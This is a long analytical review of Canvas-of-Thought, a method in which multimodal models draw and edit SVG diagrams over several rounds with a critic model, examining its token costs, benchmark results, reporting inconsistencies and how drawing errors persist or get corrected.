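The notes are useful because the first thought ended with a plan to recalculate the layout, and the software is about to discard that thought. In the second round, the model works with bars 70 pixels wide, gaps of 25 and a margin of 20:

x₁ = 20

x₂ = 20 + 70 + 25 = 115

x₃ = 115 + 70 + 25 = 210

The third bar now ends at x = 280, which leaves a margin of 20 on the right as well. The bars are 450, 284 and 243 pixels high and all end at y = 470. Since SVG measures y downwards from the top, their tops are at y = 20, 186 and 227. The model puts these numbers into a new drawing, along with the right colour, rounded corners and repositioned text, then uses `replace_element` to replace all of `main_svg` with it.

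In the third round, the model looks at the result, decides that it matches the original and removes `analysis`. Because the notes were outside the drawing, removing them doesn't affect the chart. But their text remains in the action history, as part of the call that inserted them. The model then ends the loop by writing the complete SVG code as its answer.

### What a correction costs

Sun and colleagues claim that the computation needed to correct an error on the canvas is "independent of historical trajectory depth", meaning that it doesn't grow with the number of steps the model has already taken. Whether this is true depends on what one counts, because the model has to read the prompt before it can write the edit.

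For writing, the claim holds. Moving the blue rectangle to x = 110 takes this call:

```
{"name": "modify_element", "arguments": {"targetId": "r1", "attrs": {"x": "110"}}}
```

This edit is 82 characters long, regardless of how many edits came before it or how large the drawing is. Rewriting the three-element drawing takes about 155 characters, so the edit is roughly half as long. The savings are much greater for larger drawings. *Vector-Bench* (Gupta and Hebbar, 2026) tested models on repairing 40 damaged SVG drawings, which average 85 elements and 7,370 characters, or about 86 characters per element. Rewriting such a drawing with N elements therefore takes about 86N characters. Rewriting the average drawing takes 90 times as many characters as changing one attribute by name. A one-attribute edit is about as long as one element, so such edits take fewer characters than a rewrite until the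 model has to change nearly everything.

In one of these drawings, a market scene, the model had to remove a stray price sticker, make a red pear green and straighten a bicycle's handlebar. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded, but it had to return the entire drawing in a response of 3,521 tokens. On a canvas, the same edits would take one deletion and two modifications, probably fewer than 200 tokens in total, not counting any reasoning about what to change.

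Rewriting the whole drawing also gives the model more chances to break something. Across 34 models and 1,360 attempts, only 20% of outputs left the rest of the drawing unchanged, though 38% hit the output-length limit, which made the result look worse. An edit by name can't change the code of elements it doesn't name.

How many tokens an edit saves depends on how much has to change. In *Copy-as-Decode*, writing out the full text took 34% more tokens than a compact edit format on one set of edits, 105% more on another and about 15 times as many on a third. These figures don't measure how often a model gets the edit right, because they compare the formats using correct edits known in advance. According to *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, the usual formats for small code changes often make models less accurate, because disconnected pieces of code are unnatural to write. Yang and colleagues found the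 opposite with function calls, where the model only has to fill in a few values. Canvas-of-Thought uses this kind of call to modify an attribute, but the model still has to write SVG to insert or replace an element.

The claim doesn't hold for reading. *LEDGER* (2026), which presents a system for editing long documents, uses as its main baseline a method that changes only one section but puts the whole document into the prompt for every edit. Canvas-of-Thought has a milder form of this problem. If the task, instructions and pictures take up B tokens and each round adds r tokens to the record, the model reads about

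B + r(t − 1)

tokens in round t. With B = 5,000 and r = 300, for example, it reads 5,000 tokens in the first round and 6,500 in the sixth. An increase of 30% is tolerable, and with a limit of six rounds it can't get much worse. In a run of 200 rounds, the last prompt would be almost 65,000 tokens long, and correcting one coordinate would mean processing all of it. *Causal Edit Serialization* (2026) makes a similar distinction for text, where the cost of continuing depends on whether the model keeps the list of edits in its context or only the edited result.

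The bar-chart example doesn't show the savings in writing either, because the model replaced the whole drawing at once instead of making small edits. This was reasonable, since every bar needed a new position, size, colour and corner shape, and a call that modifies all these attributes is longer than the bar itself. The old bars may also not have had identifiers, as the instructions mention an identifier only for the drawing as a whole.

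After that, the model wrote the complete drawing again in its answer. If one copy takes D tokens, the model wrote 2D tokens of SVG, plus the notes and the call to remove them. A model that rewrote the drawing correctly on its first attempt would have needed only D. Sun and colleagues compare their system mainly with methods that write a new version in every round, and six versions would take 6D. The canvas therefore saves tokens here only if the alternative needs more than two versions.

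The second copy is avoidable, because the software already holds the finished drawing and could submit it directly. Having the model write it out also risks errors. After one large replacement, the model can copy the code from its last call, but after ten small modifications it would have to combine the first draft with all ten changes from the action history. A mistake there would make the submitted drawing wrong even if the canvas was correct. For a question with a short answer, such as an angle, the model doesn't have to repeat the drawing.

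Liu and colleagues measured the tokens and time the complete loop used on physics problems with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Per task, Canvas-of-Thought used 36,600 input tokens, more than twice the 15,070 used when the model answered directly. Output rose by only about a third, from 1,740 tokens to 2,330, but the model calls took 209 seconds in total instead of 59, about three and a half times as long.

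## Canvas-of-Thought: what the measurements show

Sun and colleagues tested whether the extra rounds produce better answers from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on three benchmarks, RBench-V, VCode and MathVista.

### What the benchmarks ask

*RBench-V* (Guo, Chu and colleagues, 2025) contains 803 problems that a person would normally solve by drawing: 176 on mathematics, 157 on physics, 195 on counting and 275 on games. The solver may need to add a line to a triangle, trace a ray of light, mark the objects already counted or follow a ball as it bounces off walls. Senior undergraduates answered 82.3% correctly. The score depends only on the final answer, so a model can do well without drawing. Guo and colleagues found that models often turn geometry problems into algebra and solve them in text.

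*VCode* (Lin, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) asks a model to copy an image as SVG. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, then sees only the rendered copy and answers a question about the original. If the original shows three sheep and the copy only two, GPT-4o-mini will probably give the wrong answer when asked how many sheep there are. The 464 images and questions come from older benchmarks: 218 on general subjects, 146 at college level and 100 on perception, such as counting objects or judging which is closer. GPT-4o-mini gets 61.7% right with the original images, so even perfect copies wouldn't be expected to score much higher.

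*MathVista* (2023) tests mathematical reasoning about pictures. It combines questions from 28 older datasets with three new sets, which cover puzzle figures, graphs of functions and figures from academic papers. Sun and colleagues report results for four categories: algebra, geometry, questions about general images and questions about figures such as charts.

Plain chain of thought got one attempt at each question, while the canvas got up to six rounds. Writing and running programs also had a limit of six, as did "iterative reflection", in which the model criticises and revises its own answer. Tree of thoughts, which explores several lines of reasoning, had a limit of ten. These limits don't equalise computation, because a canvas round with a separate critic takes two model calls.

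### The main scores

All scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Test | GPT-5, plain | GPT-5, canvas | Gemini 2.5 Pro, plain | Gemini 2.5 Pro, canvas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBench-V | 17.4 | 32.4 | 30.0 | 31.5 |
| VCode, general | 42.8 | 49.8 | 42.7 | 44.2 |
| VCode, college level | 44.5 | 46.6 | 44.5 | 47.3 |
| VCode, perception | 55.4 | 61.2 | 51.3 | 60.5 |
| MathVista, algebra | 82.9 | 83.9 | 84.7 | 86.1 |
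| MathVista, geometry | 83.2 | 82.2 | 86.1 | 89.9 |
| MathVista, general images | 54.8 | 62.0 | 69.3 | 70.9 |
| MathVista, figures | 72.1 | 72.5 | 84.4 | 84.6 |

The canvas does better in 15 of the 16 comparisons, but eight of the differences, including the one loss, are smaller than two percentage points. GPT-5's gain of 15 points on RBench-V is by far the largest difference.

Gemini's gain of 1.5 points on the same benchmark amounts to 12 questions out of 803. For a score near 30%, the standard error from the choice of questions alone is

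√(0.3 × 0.7 / 803) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

so a difference this small could easily be chance. GPT-5's gain amounts to about 120 questions and can't be.

The canvas has less of an advantage over methods that also use several rounds. On RBench-V, Gemini scores 31.8 when it writes programs, slightly more than with the canvas. GPT-5 scores only 23.5 with programs and 20.2 with tree of thoughts. On MathVista, the canvas has the highest score in six of eight cases, but in two of those it leads by just 0.1 points. GPT-5's gain on general images shrinks from 7.2 points to 2.9 when compared with iterative reflection, which scores 59.1.

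On geometry problems, where one would expect a drawing to help most, GPT-5's first-attempt score fell with the canvas and Gemini's rose. Sun and colleagues also report how often at least one of two attempts was right. By that measure, GPT-5 improves slightly with the canvas, from 86.5 to 87.0, so its first-attempt loss is weak evidence that drawing does harm. Gemini improves from 87.6 to 92.3.

### GPT-5's low starting point

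A score of 17.4 is surprisingly low for GPT-5. Sun and colleagues list 25.2 for GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, and Guo and colleagues had already measured 25.8 for OpenAI's older o3. If GPT-5 had started from 25.2, the canvas would have added 7.2 points instead of 15. Guo and colleagues' leaderboard includes neither GPT-5 nor GPT-5-mini, so we can't use it to check either score.

One possible explanation is the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Sun and colleagues don't state which level they used. The setting makes a large difference on visual questions. On one set of them in *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), GPT-5 scored 44.7% at high effort, 35.6% at low effort and 24.2% at minimal effort. GPT-5-mini scored 39.4% at medium effort, higher than GPT-5 at low or minimal effort. The version of the model may matter too. In *Seeing Is Believing?*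 (2026), a benchmark of visual illusions and anomalies, the chat version of GPT-5 scored 35.2% and GPT-5-mini 49.5%.

Newer models are just as sensitive. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 28.3% on *Game2Real-Bench* (2026) with reasoning switched off and 69.8% with the default setting.

The MathVista scores also suggest that something lowered GPT-5's results. In Sun and colleagues' plain runs, GPT-5 trails Gemini by 12.3 points on figures and 14.5 on general images. *InternVL3.5* (2025) puts GPT-5 slightly ahead on MathVista overall, with 81.9 to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 80.9.

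We are only inferring that GPT-5 ran at low effort. If it did, the canvas may have helped mostly by making the model work in several written steps, and a higher effort setting could have done the same without any drawing. Running plain GPT-5 on RBench-V at each effort level would show how much of the 15-point gain remains.

### Independent RBench-V scores

Gemini's starting point differs from the published one in the other direction. Guo and colleagues measured 20.2 for a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from May 2025, compared with 30.0 in Sun and colleagues' plain run. Most of the difference comes from physics, where the preview scored 9.6 and the later run 46.5. Physics makes up 157 of the 803 questions, so it accounts for

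(46.5 − 9.6) × 157 / 803 ≈ 7.2

of the 9.8 points. The final version of the model was presumably better than the preview, but a nearly fivefold improvement in one subject suggests that prompts, settings or grading differed as well. Scores from different papers are therefore a poor basis for judging a gain of one or two points.

The most recent independent scores appear to be from June 2026 and cover only the mathematics questions. *ATLAS* (Qin, Cao and Xie, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 54.5% in a single attempt, without drawing. The two models with a canvas scored 48.9% and 49.4% on these questions. The newer model's lead is weak evidence about the canvas itself, because the underlying models differ and Qin and colleagues used a different model as the judge. But a canvas is no longer necessary to reach such scores.

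Their second result is that Gemini 3 Flash Preview reached 61.4%, or 12 more correct answers out of 176, when it could request fresh solutions to the same problem and combine them. Extra attempts can therefore add about seven points on these questions without a canvas. Comparing six canvas rounds with one plain attempt can't show how much of a gain comes from drawing and how much from the extra attempts.

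### Gemini's total doesn't add up

The overall RBench-V score is the average of the four category scores, weighted by the number of questions. With M, P, C and G for mathematics, physics, counting and games, it is

(176M + 157P + 195C + 275G) / 803

The weighted average of Guo and colleagues' category scores for o3 (48.3, 20.4, 22.1 and 17.1) is 25.8, which matches the total they report. The same calculation for Gemini with the canvas gives about 33.2, but Sun and colleagues report 31.5 in both their main results and their ablation. Rounding could account for no more than about 0.1 points of this difference of roughly 1.7 points.

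The discrepancy is about 14 questions, more than the whole gain reported for Gemini. If the category scores are right, the canvas added 3.2 points instead of 1.5 and did better than having the model write programs. If the total is right, at least one category score is wrong. It is therefore uncertain which of the two methods worked better for Gemini.

### Does the canvas help without the critic?

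An ablation removes parts of a system to find out what each one contributes. Sun and colleagues compare iterative reflection with the canvas alone, and then with the canvas plus the critic:

| Model and row label | RBench-V | VCode, general | VCode, college level | VCode, perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, "Iterative Reflection" | 17.4 | 42.8 | 44.5 | 55.4 |
| GPT-5, canvas alone | 26.9 | 44.6 | 45.2 | 59.7 |
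| GPT-5, canvas and critic | 32.4 | 49.8 | 46.6 | 61.2 |
| Gemini, "Iterative Reflection" | 30.0 | 42.7 | 44.5 | 51.3 |
| Gemini, canvas alone | 30.8 | 43.8 | 45.3 | 56.1 |
| Gemini, canvas and critic | 31.5 | 44.2 | 47.3 | 60.5 |

The "Iterative Reflection" rows are mislabelled. All eight of their scores are the plain chain-of-thought scores from the main results. The next row therefore adds both the canvas and the chance to work over several rounds, although the label implies that the baseline already had that chance.

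The main VCode results contain separate scores for iterative reflection. For GPT-5 they are 43.9, 42.5 and 59.2, and for Gemini 39.1, 45.2 and 56.4. Subtracting these from the scores of the canvas alone changes the gains considerably:

| Model and VCode part | Gain according to the ablation | Gain over the reflection scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, general | 44.6 − 42.8 = 1.8 | 44.6 − 43.9 = 0.7 |
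| GPT-5, college level | 45.2 − 44.5 = 0.7 | 45.2 − 42.5 = 2.7 |
| GPT-5, perception | 59.7 − 55.4 = 4.3 | 59.7 − 59.2 = 0.5 |
| Gemini, general | 43.8 − 42.7 = 1.1 | 43.8 − 39.1 = 4.7 |
| Gemini, college level | 45.3 − 44.5 = 0.8 | 45.3 − 45.2 = 0.1 |
| Gemini, perception | 56.1 − 51.3 = 4.8 | 56.1 − 56.4 = −0.3 |

After the correction, the two largest gains in the ablation, both on perception, disappear. The perception part has only 100 questions, so differences of 0.5 and 0.3 points amount to less than one answer. But the correction raises Gemini's gain on general questions from 1.1 to 4.7 points. Across all of VCode, the average gain, weighted by the number of questions, falls from 2.0 to 1.3 points for GPT-5 and rises from 1.8 to 2.2 for Gemini.

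Another problem is that all six reflection scores are identical, to the decimal, to those Lin and colleagues published for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro when each model drew a single copy without revising it. Sun and colleagues probably took them from that earlier paper, in which case the scores don't measure reflection.

If so, there are two sets of scores for plain, unrevised drawing with the same models. The perception scores differ by 3.8 points for GPT-5 and 5.1 for Gemini, about as much as the canvas alone is supposed to add. Sun and colleagues write that the canvas alone brings "notable improvements over the baseline", but the VCode data don't support that, because the size of the improvement depends so heavily on which baseline is used.

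Canvas-of-Thought does seem to include a run of iterative reflection, because it shows drawings made with that method and measures how similar they are to the originals. It measures similarity with SigLIP, which uses a trained vision model to compare the content of two images. On perception images, Gemini's drawings score 66.9 with plain chain of thought, 69.5 with reflection and 72.3 with the canvas. On general images the scores are 68.9, 68.1 and 69.7, in the same order. This is some evidence for the complete canvas system, though a drawing can resemble the original and still omit the detail needed to answer a question.

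On RBench-V, the canvas alone raises GPT-5's score from 17.4 to 26.9, which is 3.4 points above writing programs. With Gemini, it scores 0.8 points above plain reasoning and one point below writing programs. The case for the canvas alone on this benchmark therefore depends on GPT-5's gain, which is measured from a doubtful baseline.

### The critic and the missing comparison

The evidence for the critic is better because it does not depend on the mislabelled row. Adding the critic raises all eight scores in the ablation. GPT-5 gains 5.5 points on RBench-V and 5.2 on VCode's general questions, while Gemini gains 4.4 on perception and between 0.4 and 2.0 elsewhere.

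It's less clear what produces these gains. Sun and colleagues don't say whether the model still sees its rendered drawing when they switch off the critic. If it doesn't, some of the improvement may come simply from seeing the drawing. The critic can also contribute to the solution. In a triangle-counting example, it points out a missing line and also gives the correct answer, 10. Sun and colleagues name GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as critics but don't specify which one checked whose work, so GPT-5 may have had help from a model that scored higher on RBench-V.

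The complete system still beats both sets of plain scores on every part of VCode. With it, GPT-5 scores 51.3 overall, weighted by the number of questions, which is 5.2 points above Sun and colleagues' own plain run and 4.5 above Lin and colleagues'. Gemini scores 48.7, which is 3.6 and 3.9 points above the same two baselines. This is Sun and colleagues' most convincing result, although it doesn't show that editing individual elements caused the improvement.

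A test of that would give a model the same rounds, renders and criticism, but make it rewrite the whole drawing each time. Lin and colleagues' VCoder revises drawings this way, but they ran it on Claude 4 Opus and also gave it specialist vision models that locate objects, trace their outlines and read text. VCoder raised Claude's overall score from 41.7 to 54.0, higher than either model reached with the canvas. On general questions, the vision tools alone raised the score from 37.5 to 54.1, and the full system with revision scored 54.2. At least on those questions, the information from the vision tools helped far more than the rounds of revision.

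### Token costs

Plain chain of thought uses fewer tokens than the canvas, whatever the canvas saves over methods that rewrite the drawing in every round. On RBench-V, GPT-5 used about 1,000 tokens per question with the canvas and 700 without it, or roughly 40% more. Gemini used 7,200 with the canvas and 1,300 without it, or five and a half times as many.

The two models therefore needed very different numbers of extra tokens for each additional correct answer. Over 803 questions, GPT-5 used about 240,000 extra tokens and got 120 more answers right, or 2,000 tokens per additional correct answer. Gemini used 4.7 million extra tokens and got 12 more right, or about 390,000 tokens each. With the recalculated total of 33.2, Gemini's figure would be closer to 180,000.

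These token counts include only what the model writes, not what it has to reread in every round. GPT-5's average is too low for it to have used all six rounds on most questions. Six rounds in 1,000 tokens would leave fewer than 170 for each round's thought and tool call, so many runs probably ended after one or two edits.

### Code and replication

Sun and colleagues publish the prompts they used for VCode but don't appear to have released code or the models' individual answers. They set the sampling temperature to 0, which makes a model choose the most likely next token and reduces variation between runs. Except for the second attempts on MathVista, they report one score per condition, with no error bars.

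No one seems to have independently replicated the three benchmark results as of December 2026. Liu and colleagues' physics experiments show that others can rebuild the system from its description, but the experiments can't establish whether GPT-5's starting score on RBench-V was 17.4 or which of Gemini's two totals is right.

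## When a wrong element stays on the canvas

Sun and colleagues publish two runs in which the critic catches a mistake in a drawing and the final answer is right. If the critic had missed these mistakes, one would almost certainly have led to a wrong answer, while the other probably would have made no difference.

### A missing line

In the first run, the model has to count triangles. The figure in the question is a large triangle with three lines running from its top corner to the base. Any two points on the base form a triangle with the top corner, so a figure with n points on the base contains

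C(n, 2) = n(n − 1) / 2

triangles. The three inner lines and the two outer sides reach the base at five points, so the answer is C(5, 2) = 10. The model drew only two inner lines, which left four points and a count of C(4, 2) = 6. The critic compared the drawing with the original image and reported the missing line. The model then emptied the canvas with `clear` and drew the figure again with five points.

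Without that report, the model would very likely have answered 6. The formula is correct and the count matches the drawing, so recounting the triangles would have given 6 again. The model has instructions to keep checking the canvas for contradictions, but this canvas had none, so it could have found the error only by comparing the drawing with the original image.

Clearing the canvas also removed the text beside the drawing, which described a triangle with two inner lines. If the model had only added the third line, the drawing would have been correct, but that description and any count of 6 on the canvas would have been stale.

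The critic's second objection was that the new drawing was symmetric, while the original triangle leans to one side and has a right-angle symbol marking one line as its height. The critic added that this didn't affect the count, and in the published steps the model goes straight on to the answer. If the question had been about an angle, the same discrepancy could have led to a wrong answer.

### A line on the wrong side

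The second problem has no picture. In triangle ABC, the bisector of angle B and the bisector of the exterior angle at C meet at point D. Angle A is 27°, and the model has to find angle BDC.

The model's text extends the side BC beyond C to a point Q. The exterior angle ACQ equals A + B, and CD cuts it in half. Angle DCQ is also an exterior angle of triangle BDC, so it equals the sum of that triangle's angles at B and D:

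(A + B)/2 = B/2 + BDC

BDC = A/2 = 13.5°

The drawing extended AC instead of BC. The critic reported that the drawing and the text disagreed, and the model replaced the drawing.

Sun and colleagues call the first drawing a hallucination, but the question doesn't specify which side to extend. Extending AC instead of BC gives an exterior angle of the same size, and the bisectors of the two angles lie on the same line through C. The critic presents the extension of BC as a requirement of the original question, but the sentence it quotes comes from the model's own solution. The critic had therefore found a mismatch between the drawing and the text next to it, not an error in the geometry.

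If the critic had missed the error, the answer would probably still have been 13.5°, because the derivation followed the text. Relying on the picture could have led to a wrong answer. In the first drawing, the bisector of the marked angle points away from D, to the other side of BC. A model looking for D there might have bisected the exterior angle at B as well, which gives 90° − 13.5° = 76.5°. This is only a guess at how the run could have failed.

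### How errors persist

The simplest case is a false element that nobody corrects. Such elements were common in 2025. *DeepSketcher* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and a specialised model turn pictures of maths problems into drawing code. People who inspected the results judged fewer than 10% successful. Current models draw much better, but a single false element can be enough to produce a wrong answer. In another example from Sun and colleagues, the model had to find angle ADB and swapped the labels C and D in its drawing. The critic noticed the swap because it had the original figure. Without that correction, the model would have worked out the original's angle ACB and reported it as ADB.

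A correct element can also become outdated when the model changes something else. Aryashad and Jin (2026), in *A Validated Dataset and Benchmark for Coherent Multi-Diagram SysML Models*, tested a similar situation with three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Luna, Terra and Sol). Each task contains five engineering diagrams of the same system, written as code. The model receives a change to one diagram and has to update the others. The score, F1, combines the share of necessary changes that the model made with the share of its changes that were necessary. It ranged from 97.8% to 100% for renaming an element and from 81.7% to 99.3% for removing one, but only from 39.6% to 42.7% for adding one. In one task, a new valve also belonged in two other diagrams, but all three models left those diagrams unchanged.

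Luna left a mismatch between diagrams in 20.0% of its responses, Terra in 5.7% and Sol in 1.0%. So a good model rarely leaves stale elements when it has all the code and the details of what changed. On a canvas, it usually works from a rendered image, without a list of what depends on the element it is editing. Stale elements are probably more common there, but this is an inference.

In other cases the drawing is right but the model misreads it. Grok 4.7 misread the protein gel when it mistook the position of a printed number for the position of the spot. Canvas-of-Thought makes such a mistake hard to check, because the prompt normally contains the rendered image but not its current source. If the model then writes the misread value on the canvas, perhaps in the green reserved for verified results, later rounds will start from a false element. Again, this follows from the design, but no published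 run shows it.

Finally, the critic can miss an error or object to something harmless. A needless objection uses up at least one round, and the model may damage a correct drawing while trying to fix it. *ViCo* (2026), a system that trains models to redraw charts, penalises misleading critiques during training because a critique that misidentifies the type of chart can make the next version worse than it would have been without any critique.

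### What disappears with the thoughts

The critic in the angle problem could notice the mismatch only because the model had written its method on the canvas. The critic never receives the model's written thought, and the software discards that thought right after the edit. If the model had mentioned the extension of BC only in its thought, the critic and the model in the next round would have had just the question, which allows either extension, and the drawing, which shows one of them, so neither could have seen a disagreement.

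The software can't distinguish faulty arguments from sound ones, so it discards both. In the angle problem, the text was sound and the drawing needed changing. The danger is greatest when the question has no picture and the model writes little on the canvas. When the model copies an image as SVG, the drawing can still be checked against the original image. For other tasks, a short note beside each figure, such as "exterior angle: extend BC beyond C", would record what the model meant to draw and add only a few tokens.

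*Keep the Image in Mind* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a text-only "Visual Board" that lists the model's observations of the image, uncertain details and conclusions separately. In one example, the model concluded that a solid had an octahedron at its centre, but it had wrongly recorded answer option A as a tetrahedron, so it chose "none of the above". A critic without access to the image flagged the mismatch between the two entries and requested another look. The model then corrected its description of option A and chose that answer.

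### What a critic can compare

A critic without the original image can find contradictions but not a consistent error. Given the triangle count, such a critic would have found no contradiction between "two inner lines" and "six triangles." Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their critic can miss a visual mistake when everything else agrees with it.

They also tested the critic on 500 geometry questions. Adding it raised accuracy from 36.8% to 48.8% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 50.8% to 58.75% for an 8-billion-parameter model. With the stronger Qwen3.8-Flash, accuracy fell from 69.8% to 68.5%, a difference of about seven questions that could easily be chance. The version without a critic also used 60% fewer tokens. For this model, switching off the critic also switched off a separate check against the image, so the result reflects the removal of both.

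Another reason Qwen3.8-Flash gained nothing may be that it acted as its own critic. A model that sees two lines where there are three may well see two again when it checks its drawing. Canvas-of-Thought carries the same risk when the solving model checks its own SVG copies. Its prompt does include an explicit instruction to review the drawing at the start of a new turn, which is a sensible precaution. Zhu and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers swapped the image during a task. When a model remarked that it was checking its work as it kept writing, it didn't reliably look at the image again, but an explicit instruction in a new turn could make it do so.

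One model may be able to do both jobs. *IntroSVG* (2026) trains a single model to draw and to criticise, using its failed drawings as training material, and reports that the model can use helpful feedback to correct itself. Canvas-of-Thought, however, prompts ordinary models that haven't had this training.

*What, Whether and How?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed figures on how well models check visual reasoning. It tests them as process reward models, which score every step of a solution instead of just the answer. Five annotators labelled 12,714 steps from 1,206 solutions by models that crop and zoom. Gemini 2.5 Flash was far too lenient, judging 78.9% of correct samples rightly but only 38.8% of incorrect ones. GPT-4o recognised 64% of cases where a model had overlooked an object, but fewer than 5% of cases where it had used a tool wrongly. People recognised more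 than 80% of both. Most of the models also judged text steps more accurately than steps that extracted part of an image.

These numbers warrant caution because they come from older models that cropped images rather than drawing on them. The paper also reports an overall accuracy of 36.8% for Gemini, which is lower than its accuracy on either correct or incorrect samples. That's impossible if all three figures were calculated the same way on the same samples.

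Still, the rates show how a lenient critic would perform on a canvas. If it judged ten elements one by one and one of them was wrong, it would raise 9 × 0.211 ≈ 1.9 false objections on average and catch the wrong element 39% of the time. Only about one objection in six would be justified. The solving model would have to decide which objections to ignore, using the same visual perception that produced the error.

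Some newer drawing systems give the critic more information. In *Figures as Programs* (2026), it receives both the SVG code and the render, because text that overflows its box may be visible only in the render. In the triangle example, the critic could have used the code to determine exactly how many lines the model had drawn, but it would still have had to count the lines in the original correctly. *Crafter* (2026) adds ordinary programs that check for overflowing text, misplaced arrow ends, overlaps and missing components, since models tend to miss these.

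A program can also compare the images directly. *RECODE* (2025), which redraws charts as code, tried several kinds of critic and chose the average squared difference between pixels. This avoids misreadings but doesn't separate important differences from harmless ones. In a drawing of 500 by 350 pixels, an inner line measuring 200 by 2 pixels covers about 0.2% of the area. Making the leaning triangle symmetric moves all five lines that meet at the top corner, which can change up to ten times as many pixels. This critic would give the harmless difference a much larger error than the missing line.

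### Errors planted on purpose

Aryashad and Jin also planted errors in their diagrams and asked the same three models to repair them. When the damage kept a diagram from rendering, the models received the error message and fixed between 98.0% and 99.8% of cases. When the diagram still rendered but its content was wrong, they fixed between 48.3% and 64.3%. The results depended heavily on the type of error:

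| Planted error | Luna | Terra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation points to the wrong element | 76% | 94% | 94% |
| Relation reversed | 77% | 87% | 92% |
| Element renamed | 70% | 81% | 84% |
| Two names exchanged | 22% | 49% | 67% |
| Relation deleted | 37% | 32% | 40% |
| Requirement removed | 8% | 8% | 9% |

Missing content was the hardest to repair, because it leaves no incorrect statement for the model to notice. The line missing from the triangle was an error of this kind. In one test, a brake controller's supply-voltage requirement was missing, and Sol reversed a correct relation between two other requirements instead of restoring it. However, a repair was scored as correct only if it matched the original and left everything else unchanged, so a model that restored a requirement under a different name probably got no credit.

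The models had two advantages over a model working on a canvas. They knew that something needed repair, and they had four intact diagrams to compare with the damaged one. But they had only one attempt and worked from code without seeing the rendered diagrams.

No published study seems to have planted an error in an editable canvas and measured how many rounds it survives. Experiments with altered text notes and corrupted pictures have instead examined the effect on the answer.

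The figures from Zhou and colleagues allow only a very rough estimate of how often an error survives repeated checks. If a critic had an independent 39% chance of catching an error in each round, the error would survive six rounds about 5% of the time (0.61⁶). If a critic that misses an error once always misses it again, the error would survive 61% of the time. The actual figure is probably between these, and closer to 61% when the same critic keeps looking at an unchanged drawing. An experiment could settle this by planting the same error in many canvases and varying the critic and the number of rounds.

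### How rarely a picture changes the plan

Zhang and colleagues looked at what a model does after it has altered a picture. Their DeepSketcher model, which has 7 billion parameters, learned from drawings made with code. When it solves a problem, it changes the picture as numbers inside the model. They took 253 solutions to maths problems in which the model had made such a change and sorted them by its effect on the reasoning:

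| Effect of the picture | Solutions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Overturned an earlier assumption or direction | 5 | 5 |
| Made the existing reasoning more precise | 126 | 50 |
| Gathered information | 122 | 54 |
| Total | 253 | 109 |

The model changed course in only five solutions (2%). All five ended correctly, but five cases are too few to estimate the true success rate precisely. Even if the rate were 55%, all five would succeed about one time in twenty.

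The 144 wrong answers are more informative. The picture didn't make the model change its approach in any of them. Some of these mistakes may have been in the arithmetic, where a picture wouldn't have helped.

Pictures seemed to help somewhat. A version of the model trained only on text solved 97 of the same 253 problems, 12 fewer. But most of the benefit must have come from added information or detail, since the picture overturned an assumption in only five solutions. Zhu and colleagues saw a similar pattern with their text board, where most updates kept or extended the recorded evidence and few corrected it. A large share of the errors on a canvas may therefore survive because the model doesn't use its drawing to check its earlier assumptions.

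### Filtering and voting

Instead of correcting a doubtful solution, a system can produce several and discard the weakest. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Thinking with Images*, do this for models that crop and zoom. Their method has the model try each question up to 32 times and estimates the reliability of each attempt from the model's uncertainty about its own words. For each token, the uncertainty is the entropy

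h = −Σ p log p

where p is the probability of each possible next token. If two tokens are equally likely, h is 0.69. If one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%, h is 0.06. The method calculates one reliability score w_m for the part of the attempt that calls the tools and another, w_r, for the part that derives the answer. Each score is the average of the highest entropies in that part, with a minus sign, so values closer to zero are better.

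The first eight attempts set the thresholds. The method drops attempts whose score falls in the lowest 40% for either part, then lets the rest vote on the answer. Each vote has the weight

C = exp(Δ / (|w_m + w_r| τ))

where Δ is the increase from w_m to w_r, or zero if there is none, and τ is a setting that controls how much the weights differ. The idea is that a useful crop should make the model more certain afterwards. For example, an attempt with w_m = −0.6 and w_r = −0.3 has a weight of 1.4 if τ is 1. For Qwen3-VL-Thinking, Li and colleagues set τ to 0.1, which gives the same attempt a weight of 28. An attempt that doesn't become more certain has a weight of 1, so a few attempts can easily decide the vote.

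On V\*, the test about small details in images, this model scored 76.0% with a single attempt, 78.8% with an ordinary majority vote and 83.4% with the full method. Weighted voting without the uncertainty thresholds reached 80.8%, and filtering without weighted voting reached 81.9%. The gain over ordinary voting was largest on LogicVista, a test of logical reasoning about pictures, where the score rose from 46.4% to 61.7%. Another version of Qwen3-VL, which already scored 90.9% on V\* with ordinary voting, improved by only two points.

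The method stops early when the attempts agree, which saved 61% of the tokens on V\*. If that saving is relative to running all 32 attempts, the method still uses about as many tokens as 12 attempts.

For a canvas, the method would draw the figure many times and ignore the drawings with the lowest confidence. This could help with the triangle if the model sometimes detected three lines and had lower confidence when it detected two. If it detected two lines with high confidence in most attempts, the wrong drawing would pass the filter and win the vote. The method also never repairs an element, so one small mistake can spoil an otherwise good attempt.

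Zhou and colleagues intervene earlier, at each step. The model proposes eight next steps, and a second model scores them and picks the best. Three of the four models they tested improved by 1% to 8%, while the fourth, PixelReasoner, improved little or not at all. This method can work even if the second model scores too generously, as long as it ranks a bad step below a better one.

### Versions and checkpoints

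Another precaution is to keep earlier versions of the canvas. *Crafter* revises a figure for up to four rounds and goes back to the best version so far if a revision makes the figure worse. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) has a model compare two saved versions of a web page to decide which to keep, and also runs fixed checks on the rendered page. If the model that drew the symmetric triangle had acted on the harmless objection to it and lost an inner line while redrawing, the software could have restored the drawing with five points on the base from a saved version.

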